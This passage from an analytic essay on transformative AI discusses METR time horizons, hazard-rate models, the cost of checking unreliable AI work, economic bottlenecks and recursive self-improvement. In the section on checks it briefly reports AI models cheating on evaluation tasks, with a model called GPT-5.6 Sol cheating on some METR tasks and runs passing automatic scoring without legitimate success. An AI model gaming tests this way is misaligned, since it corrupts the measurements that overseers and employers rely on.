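| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2 h 4 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1 h 50 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
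| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5 h 36 min | 3 h 6 min | 0.18 |

All six models have shorter 80% horizons than constant risk predicts, and Claude Opus 4.6's is less than a third of the prediction. The six results are weaker evidence than independent results would be, because METR ran all the models on largely the same tasks. The margins of error are also wide, and for four of the six models, Ord's prediction falls inside METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon.

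The 80% horizon is also sensitive to the choice of tasks and the method of fitting the curve. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 27 minutes for 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes for 50%. After METR changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its method, the 50% figure was almost the same but the 80% figure had nearly doubled. In a note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), a METR researcher suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and can't easily rule out an increase of 50%. All six models would still fall short of Ord's prediction with 20% added, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass it with 50% added.

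Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is especially uncertain. METR describes it as at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most about 0.19.

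METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

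### Whether the risk changes during a task

The short 80% horizons might mean that agents fail mostly near the beginning of a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*).

Here *λ* sets the time scale. If *κ* is 1, the risk is constant. If *κ* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/*κ*) times the 50% horizon. Hamilton's estimates of *κ* for the best models were between 0.6 and 0.9. A *κ* of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, close to most of METR's figures.

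These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail as they proceed. If so, they do worse than he had thought on short tasks and better on very long ones.

Hamilton's estimate of about 0.37 for people's *κ* suggests that their success falls even more slowly with task length. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Since the longer tasks are eight times as long, a constant risk of failure would put the testers' success rate on them below 1%. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which appears to be a slip.) People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but the testers also differed in ability, and the most able could account for much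 of the success on long tasks.

Differences between tasks could create the same pattern for AI agents. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are easy, with a 50% horizon of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes. The ratio would be 0.21, well below 0.32, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works on a task.

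METR's tasks do differ in this way. Among those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but do after that. An extra minute of human time therefore doesn't always add the same risk of failure.

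Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't show whether risk falls during a task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Repeated runs provide more information. If risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds, provided that the runs are independent and long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones.

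Zhao found no clear evidence that risk falls during a task. For the typical leading model, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as a single run of a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that risk rises during a task, perhaps because early mistakes cause later ones. Alternatively, a task's difficulty for AI might grow faster than the time a person needs. The result also weakens in METR's newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

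The uncertainty matters most for very high success rates. The 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be about four minutes if risk were constant, but about 47 seconds on the type of curve METR uses. Ord reports that the Weibull curve makes 99% horizons another 20 times shorter, which would leave a few seconds. The two curves fit the existing data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

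### When an unreliable system is worth using

An employer can use a system that often fails if checking its work is much cheaper than doing the work. Let *H* be the cost of having a person do a task, *c* the cost of one attempt by an AI, *k* the cost of checking the result, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the check always works and a person redoes every failure, the average cost of using AI is

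*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Using AI costs less on average than having a person do the task when *c* + *k* is less than *pH*. Suppose a person costs $400 (*H*), an attempt $10 (*c*) and a check $100 (*k*). AI then saves money when its success rate (*p*) is above 110 ÷ 400, or 0.275, so the employer could profit from a system that fails nearly three times out of four.

Checks sometimes miss mistakes, though. Suppose a check misses a share *m* of failures, and each missed failure costs *D*. The average cost is then

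*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × ((1 − *m*)*H* + *mD*).

If the check misses one failure in ten and a missed failure costs $20,000, each failure costs $2,360 on average. AI then saves money only if it succeeds at least about 88% of the time.

| Conditions, with *H* = $400 and *c* = $10 | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| A $100 check finds every failure | 27.5% |
| A $100 check misses one failure in ten, at $20,000 each | 88% |
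| The same, but people also make a $20,000 mistake 2% of the time | 75% |
| Nobody checks, and every failure costs $20,000 | 98% |

The third row allows for human mistakes that nobody catches, both in the original work and when a person redoes a failed attempt. Comparing AI with a person who never fails can therefore greatly overstate the success rate AI needs.

Automatic checks may miss more than one failure in ten. According to Metavert, reviewers found that at least 16% of the runs that passed automatic scoring on METR tasks longer than eight hours were not legitimate successes. If half of all attempts truly succeeded, the scoring would have let through about one failure in five. At that rate, the employer in the example would need a success rate of about 93%.

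Cheating can make a model's success rate hard to determine. METR could not give a firm time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

When the AI fails, an employer could run it again instead of asking a person to redo the task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the expected cost of getting one correct answer from a language model. With checking included, that cost is (*c* + *k*) ÷ *p* if attempts are independent and the check always works. In the first example, it equals the human cost of $400 when *p* is 0.275, so rerunning the AI becomes worthwhile at the same success rate as having a person redo its failures.

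Running an agent again helps only if it can sometimes do the task. More attempts would help GPT-5 with the third of tasks it solved inconsistently, but would only add cost on the third it never solved. *Cost-of-Pass* also found that common techniques for improving answers by using more computation usually raised the cost of a correct answer, and that better models reduced it more effectively.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for office work, using tasks from 44 occupations based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work, and examined whether AI with human oversight could do the work more cheaply and quickly than experts alone. The comparison has to include oversight because someone must read an AI-written report carefully to find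 its mistakes. A better model is more likely to write a good report, but checking it still takes as much reading.

### Cheap checks and immediate harm

An AI system can be useful for writing formal proofs even if it is very unreliable, because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in its language. Suppose a mathematician's work on a theorem would cost $50,000, and an AI attempt and its check would cost $10 together. The AI would be worth using if more than one in 5,000 independent attempts succeeded. A person would still have to make sure that the formal statement expressed the intended theorem, but would not have to read the failed proofs. The system could also work "unaided" in Karnofsky's sense, since a program would find the mistakes.

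AI research offers a current example. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run looking for improvements. Repeated timing could expose false successes, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

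METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 to make training 1% faster. AI was better value only for budgets up to a limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Because the results could be checked, it was safe to let unreliable agents try, but their ideas weren't good enough to justify a large budget.

Drug discovery lies between proofs and work that can do immediate harm. A failed molecule does little damage if researchers reject it in the laboratory, but the decisive check is a trial in patients. If a trial costs $100 million and 10% of candidates succeed, each approved drug requires an average of $1 billion of trials. Raising the success rate to 50% would reduce this to $200 million. Even free candidate drugs would therefore have limited value if most failed in trials.

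In driving, an unreliable system can kill someone before anyone checks its decision. A human supervisor would have to watch the road continuously and react within seconds, which takes as much of a person's time as driving. The checking cost *k* is then about as high as the human cost *H*, so *c* + *k* can't be less than *pH* at any success rate. To replace the driver economically, the system has to be safe without constant supervision.

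Human drivers set a high standard. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving, or about 2.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. If the risk were constant, a driver would have an even chance of driving nonstop for more than 200 years without a fatal crash. METR's horizons are not directly comparable, since most failures on its tasks would harm nobody, but a success rate of 50% or 80% is little help in judging whether a system could do such a job.

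An AI driver would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death for its developers to be 95% confident that it had met the human standard of no more than one death per 80 million miles. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common, but they then have to assume that a system with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer fatal ones.

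## Whether the system must be general

A self-driving car could be safer than any human driver and still do only one thing. Whether AI this narrow could be transformative depends on what "general" means and on how much each kind of work in an economy limits the others.

### One system, many systems or broad effects

A single AI system can be general by having many skills, as a person does. A collection of systems can be general even if no single system in it is, just as an airline can fly planes and settle accounts even if no employee can do both. A technology such as electricity can also be general in its effects without having any skills.

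*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many AI systems together do most of what people do, which Drexler called "comprehensive AI services". Each system provides a service, such as translating text, designing aircraft or developing new services. When someone needs a task done that no system can do yet, development tools build or adapt one that can. Drexler was arguing against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that keeps rewriting itself, which he thought would add nothing of compelling value.

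He pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile. Broad services cover larger regions, and the gaps are tasks for which nobody has built a service. To find the right service, software could turn a request into a long list of numbers and look for the service with the most similar list. Online shops already use this method to match searches to products.

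Drexler argues for specialisation because much knowledge comes in blocks that have little to do with each other. Learning organic chemistry gives almost no help with financial management, so different people or machines can learn the two at the same time. He also cites a 2017 translation system with thousands of small networks and a component that chose a few of them for each piece of a sentence. During training, the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles.

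Developers have since moved towards broader systems than this picture suggests, training one large model on text from nearly every field and adapting it to many products. But Drexler did not think that a service had to be limited to narrow knowledge. A good translator needs to know some chemistry and history, yet translation is still a bounded task. A company could use the same broad model in many narrow services.

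A broad model has its clearest economic advantage in rare tasks, where a purpose-built system may never earn back the one-off cost of building it. Narrow systems could therefore take over the common tasks and leave many rare ones to people. How much those remaining tasks matter depends on how easily the economy can do without them.

### How much work AI must take over

A bottleneck is a task that nobody has automated and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who divide their time equally among 100 tasks, and every product needs each task exactly once. If AI does half of the tasks for nothing, the workers can move to the other half, with two people on each task, and output doubles. When a share *s* of the tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of

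1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

AI would have to take over about 97% of tasks to match the 33-fold rise in average income since 1800. Taking over 90% would raise output only tenfold, so the next seven percentage points would more than triple output.

Most economies are less rigid than this factory. Economists describe how easily one thing can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to others and people use about 5% more of it relative to the others, *σ* is about 0.5. At *σ* = 0 people need tasks in fixed proportions, as in the factory. As long as *σ* is below 1, people respond to a cheaper task by using more of it but spending a smaller share of their money on it. Output then rises by a factor of

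(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)).

At *σ* = 0.5, this gain is the square of the factory's. Automating half of the tasks raises output fourfold, and raising it 33-fold requires automating about 83% of them.

The gain has two parts. Free tasks no longer limit total output, so output is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) even if nobody changes jobs. Moving all the workers into the remaining tasks then multiplies it by another 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). If the workers cannot move, a 33-fold rise at *σ* = 0.5 requires 97% of tasks to be free instead of 83%, and output in the factory would not rise at all.

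| Share of tasks that become free | Fixed proportions, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, workers move | *σ* = 0.5, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Half | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Share needed for a 33-fold rise | 97% | 91% | 83% | 99.97% |

The columns in which workers move assume that everyone is equally good at every remaining task. Korinek and colleagues point out that a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. The true gains therefore probably lie between the last column and the others. The formulas also leave out new inventions and investment in more equipment, which could raise output further.

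This arithmetic doesn't depend on how many AI systems do the work. A thousand narrow systems that each did one task would raise output as much as one system that did all thousand, provided they cost the same in total and worked together as well as the parts of the single system. Drexler's services could therefore have effects as broad as electricity's without any single system being general. The argument from bottlenecks shows only that such effects require AI systems to cover most tasks between them.

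### Evidence for weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set *σ* at 0.3. Their choice rests partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A meta-analysis of such studies favoured an elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for *σ*, because some of the replacement comes from firms automating more tasks rather than using more of one task to make up for another.

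They also point to computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are used everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this fall, despite the growth in computing, if the elasticity is low.

On these assumptions, even a very large advance in one field raises GDP only a little. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at *σ* = 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Making all cognitive work free, which they put at a third of GDP, would add only 18% at *σ* = 0.3. Both calculations hold the allocation of workers and machines fixed, so they correspond to the last column of the table.

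American history also supports the case for breadth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from giving tasks to machines that were improving much faster than the people who had done them.

That estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary.

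The value of *σ* is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which originates in a study of only three broad groups of occupations, and they note that some other estimates are above 1. At 1 or above, the bottleneck argument fails, because making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti consider that result absurd enough to favour a value below 1. But economists have estimated *σ* from fairly ordinary changes in prices and technology, and nobody has observed how people would reorganise an economy if a third of work cost nothing.

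### What weak links do to growth

Bottlenecks can delay rapid growth without preventing it. Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which showed that bottlenecks can hold back growth even when machines do most tasks. The paper also showed that growth can become explosive if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

To see how long this might take, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the version where automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Whether some tasks will always need people makes almost no difference over the next 75 years.

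In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, the model produces infinite income before 2060, meaning in practice that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Whether machines can do the last few tasks therefore determines long-run growth, but growth can be several times its usual rate for years before those tasks limit it.

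Forecasts for the next decade depend more on how much work AI will affect. For small changes, the productivity gain is roughly the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the percentage cost saving on that work. If AI cut costs by a quarter on 4% of all work, productivity would rise by about 1%. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of about this size in 2024, which Jones and Tonetti report as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra total factor productivity growth a year for a decade.

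Aghion and Bunel (2024) disputed some of the empirical choices behind Acemoglu's figure and calculated an extra 0.7 points a year, at least seven times as much. Even that is well short of the 2 to 4 extra points a year that the productivity definition of transformative AI requires. But any such estimate becomes outdated if AI spreads to more tasks than its author assumed. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, while their extreme scenario adds about 20 times as much to GDP by 2030, mainly because AI reaches far more of the work and saves more on it.

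### Bottlenecks in software

Weak links can appear even within one occupation, such as software development. AI now writes a lot of code, but someone still has to decide what to build, check that the code works and release it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. The fixed-proportions formula would give a 30% rise if coding had taken up about 23% of developers' time, then took no time at all, and developers spent the time saved on the rest of their work.

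*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, shows that the extra code piled up at the review stage in a study of 802 developers at a company with a "2x" productivity mandate. Programmers there submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. As AI came to write about 90% of these requests, their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many requests to review.

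The company coped partly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to approval, even among requests of the same size by the same person in the same month.

These results support the idea of a bottleneck, but they also show how a firm can get around one. By the study's figures, people still reviewed more than twice as many requests as before. The number of changes that each developer later had to undo rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, so quality did not obviously collapse. But undone changes include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and the harm from skipping human review might not show up for years.

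A larger data set has a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than others but completed only 21% more tasks, and they spent 91% more time on review. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of teams that adopt it.

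### Automating research alone

Research might be an exception to the need for broad coverage, because a new idea can spread to every part of an economy. AI that did only research could invent machines that remove the other bottlenecks. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses the name PASTA for AI that could take over essentially all the work people do to speed up science and technology. He thinks such systems could make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more.

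PASTA requires fairly general abilities, because research includes choosing problems, running experiments, repairing equipment and persuading other people that a result matters. A collection of systems that could do all of this would have many of the skills that other jobs require. PASTA has to cover everything that would otherwise slow down research, but not jobs such as nursing or bricklaying.

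Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that broadly automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating research. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios support this view for the next few years. In the extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030, but the faster research it brings raises labour productivity by well under 1%. Research in the model still depends on physical tasks that AI cannot do, and new ideas take time to accumulate. Companies also seem unlikely to build AI that can do all research and use it for nothing else, so the benefits of automating research may rarely arrive without those of broader automation.

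Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and add 5% automation in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

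Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, and their results differ mainly because their models do. The scenarios for 2030 leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues say their figure for research is probably too low. Davidson and colleagues include that feedback in their simulation and find that bottlenecks do not change the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The disagreement about research alone is therefore largely about how strong the feedback is.

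### Whether the research loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure that feedback for AI research. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, it has improved 700-fold since 2019. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they can also produce more capable AI that helps with the search.

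Let *a* be the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithms become 1% better but AI does no more of the research. Let *b* be the percentage change in AI's capabilities that the better algorithms bring, and *c* the percentage change in the pace of research for each 1% rise in capabilities. Progress accelerates without more people or computing if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The sum has to exceed 1 because the pace of improvement must rise faster than the total already achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, for a sum of 0.8. When the algorithms become twice as good, researchers make improvements about 1.74 times as fast, but the yearly growth rate falls by 13%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, and firms have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

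Under this condition, fully automating AI research would not be enough by itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, however, progress can still slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers run short of data or computing power for experiments. AI might also write excellent code but lack the judgement to choose good ideas, which would leave people as the bottleneck.

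Cunningham and colleagues compare the model with recent experience using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on AI companies' reports of how much their engineers gain from AI. The shortfall is considerable, because over ten points 9% compounds to 2.4-fold and 15% to fourfold, but they also find that the effect has been getting stronger.

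The estimate is fragile because it depends on companies' own reports and on an index not designed for this purpose. In a note for METR (2026), two of the people who made the estimate call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the same subject, is more sceptical. It expects AI to become central to its own development, but expects friction and repeated work to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

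Even a self-sustaining loop might not transform anything outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve AI's performance on measures of AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. A system could become extremely good at making training faster without getting better at medicine or management. AI research could take the place of broad automation only if it produced AI with broad uses, or at least AI that made important discoveries in other sciences.

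### Robots as a test case

AI that could do all cognitive work but no physical work would be very broad, but physical work would remain a large bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti attribute about a third of American GDP to cognitive labour, another third to other labour, and the rest to machines, buildings and other capital. These shares allow a rough estimate of the effect. If cognitive work became free and all the displaced workers moved into physical jobs, the physical workforce would double. With the same amount of capital, output would rise by about 48% at *σ* = 0.3 and would double at *σ* = 0.5.

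That is far less than 33-fold, but it could still meet a lower standard. Spread over ten years, these gains would raise productivity by about 4% a year, which is within the threshold of three to five times the historical average, or 7%, which is above it. The acceleration would end once AI had taken over the cognitive work, unless new discoveries or better robots kept it going. The calculation also optimistically assumes that every former office worker would have the skills of an experienced builder or nurse.

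It is less clear whether AI without robots would meet Karnofsky's jobs condition, which has a threshold of half of all wages. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, cognitive work accounts for about half of American wages, so AI that could do this work, combined with a small advance in robotics, could meet the condition in the United States. In poorer countries, where more people work on farms and building sites, AI without robots would cover a smaller share of jobs.

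Robotics could matter a great deal without being essential to transformative impact. A tenfold increase in the speed of software engineering alone might count as only mildly transformative, but the same increase across many kinds of cognitive work would be a much bigger change, even without better robots. AI might also design robots that people then built, or tell less experienced workers how to do skilled repairs. The time needed for physical experiments and construction would still limit how fast any of this happened.

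Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades show that strength and dexterity are only part of the problem. A good enough robot might rewire a renovated building. But people may want a human being to negotiate a delicate business deal or help an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, even if a machine has the necessary skills, in which case better robots would not remove the bottleneck.

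AI needs much less breadth to do great harm than to speed up economic growth. Nuclear weapons similarly changed how great powers fight without having broad uses. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay AI's benefits because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Weak links also make an economy vulnerable, since damaging one essential link can disrupt everything that relies on it. His example is an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, which someone could use to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such a system would not need a robot body or skill at most human jobs.

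## Expensive narrow systems compared with cheap broad ones

An expensive AI system can be worth running if many people use what it discovers, such as a new drug. How much they gain depends largely on how much the discovery costs to use.

### A ten-billion-dollar search

Suppose an AI system costs ten billion dollars to run and finds a treatment that gives 100 million people one more healthy year each. The search costs $100 for each healthy year. If *F* is the one-off cost of the search, *N* is the number of people treated and *d* is the cost of treating one of them, the full cost of a healthy year is

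*F* ÷ *N* + *d*.

If the treatment costs $50,000 per patient, delivering it to everyone costs five trillion dollars, or 500 times as much as the search. Making the AI free would lower the cost of a healthy year from $50,100 to $50,000, while halving the price of the treatment would lower it to $25,100. That total is nearly 5% of the world's annual output, so most of the 100 million people would probably go without the treatment, and a cheaper AI would hardly help them.

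The price of the treatment still matters more than the price of the AI if most searches fail. If one search in ten succeeds, each success takes ten searches on average, and the AI's share of the cost rises to $1,000 per healthy year. If one in a hundred succeeds, it rises to $10,000, still a fifth of the price of the treatment, though it might be hard to find anyone willing to risk the trillion dollars that a hundred searches would cost. The AI's price also matters more when few people need the result. For a disease with 10,000 patients, the same ten-billion-dollar search would cost a million dollars per patient.

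A high hourly price matters much more when work must be repeated for each person. At a million dollars an hour, ten billion dollars buys 10,000 hours of an AI system's time, about as many hours as a full-time employee works in five years. That might be enough to find the treatment. If the same system spent one hour caring for each of the 100 million patients, it would cost $100 trillion, nearly the value of everything the world produces in a year.

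Mathematical results are even easier to share than drugs, because copying a proof costs almost nothing. Quanta Magazine describes an AI result from 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within a few days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems.

### Moravec on what costly machines will do

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how much processing power and memory a machine would need to match a person's general intellectual performance. He thought the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough within about a decade, but that nobody would use them to imitate people. In a passage quoted by Grace (2015), he expected people to use machines costing tens of millions of dollars for "urgent physical and mathematical problems nothing else can touch".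 He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the machine's "brain".

A machine that could do a job for less than a person may still not be used for it if other buyers will pay more for the machine's time. Suppose a machine costs $20 an hour to run, and a physics laboratory will pay $10,000 for an hour of its time. A firm that pays its bookkeepers $40 an hour can't compete with the laboratory, even though running the machine would cost less than employing a bookkeeper. Owners will sell time for bookkeeping only once they have more machines than the laboratories want.

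Grace found Moravec's figure of $1,000 hard to understand. A machine at that price, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn at least several hundred times as much. She thought a machine that lasted three years and replaced a $50-an-hour worker would be worth buying at around $1 million. Her figure seems to assume that the machine runs almost nonstop. At $50 an hour, three years of nonstop work is worth about $1.3 million. Three years of office hours is worth about $300,000, which is still 300 times Moravec's threshold. If Grace is right, expensive machines will be used for ordinary work well before their price falls to Moravec's figure.

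AI companies have only partly followed the order Moravec expected. They sell their best public models for ordinary work such as writing emails and code, because one data centre can divide its time among millions of customers. Moravec was picturing a whole supercomputer used to imitate one person. But OpenAI did use a model on famous open problems in mathematics before the public could use it.

Moravec's work also gives reason to doubt that narrow systems must be expensive. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimates that chess machines reached the level of the world champion with about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power. A machine built for one task can leave out everything the task doesn't require. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was expensive for its time, but a machine that matched Garry Kasparov at chess and could also do everything else he did would have needed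 far more hardware.

### Muehlhauser on a cure for cancer

Moravec predicts which problems costly machines will work on, but his argument doesn't show how much solving them would change the world. Muehlhauser thinks that even a universal cure for cancer would have a vastly smaller impact than AI capable of automating most human labour. He estimates that the cure would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in America and less in the rest of the world. He presumes that the economic benefits would be roughly comparable in size, and that the effects on people's energy use, technology and political freedom would be smaller, perhaps negligible.

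A gain of 2.83 years is only about 8% of the 36 years by which world life expectancy rose between the pre-industrial era and 2000, but the cure looks more impressive in money. About 3.6 million Americans are born each year, so an extra 2.83 years each adds up to about ten million years of life. At an illustrative $250,000 per year of life, the annual benefit is about $2.5 trillion, or roughly 8% of American GDP. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario for 2030 adds about the same percentage to GDP. A cancer cure could therefore be worth as much to Americans as a fairly large AI boom, and Muehlhauser's ranking holds only if automation goes much further than it does in that scenario.

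His comparison also sets a cure that has already added years to patients' lives against an AI that is only "capable of" automating most labour. A general AI worker that cost a million dollars an hour would have that capability but would replace almost nobody. For the ranking to hold, the AI also has to be cheap, governments have to permit its use, and workers have to share in the gains, which they hardly do in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

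Muehlhauser's choice of cancer as his example also matters. In a simple model of death rates, slowing ageing by half adds about 34 years to a young adult's life, 12 times as much as his cancer cure. The example is good evidence that curing one disease wouldn't be transformative, but weak evidence about a treatment for ageing.

It is also unclear whether a system could cure every cancer and do nothing else. Cancer is a large family of diseases, and a system that understood cells well enough to cure all of them would probably help against other illnesses too. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of a broad-spectrum, extremely effective cancer drug reaching the market within 20 years at 5% or less, and the chance of transformative AI in the same period at 10% or more. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because a drug has to pass trials before it reaches the market, but they suggest that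 a narrow goal can be harder to reach than a broad one.

Moravec and Muehlhauser can both be right. Owners may use their most expensive machines on problems that nothing else can solve, and most of the solutions may still change little outside their own fields.

### AlphaFold and its later effects

AlphaFold is a narrow system that produces reusable knowledge. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offer a free database of more than 200 million protein structures it has predicted. Researchers had determined roughly 200,000 structures experimentally in the previous half-century, often spending months or years on a single protein. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

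The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new structures from their own experiments. This is surprising because AlphaFold might have been expected to replace those experiments. The figure may overstate AlphaFold's effect, since productive laboratories could also be quicker to adopt new tools.

Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they still don't know whether blocking that protein will cure a patient, and the drug still has to go through trials. No one can confidently attribute a change in life expectancy or economic growth to AlphaFold. That fits Muehlhauser's view so far, although AlphaFold 2 has been widely available only since 2021, and drugs can take longer than that to reach patients.

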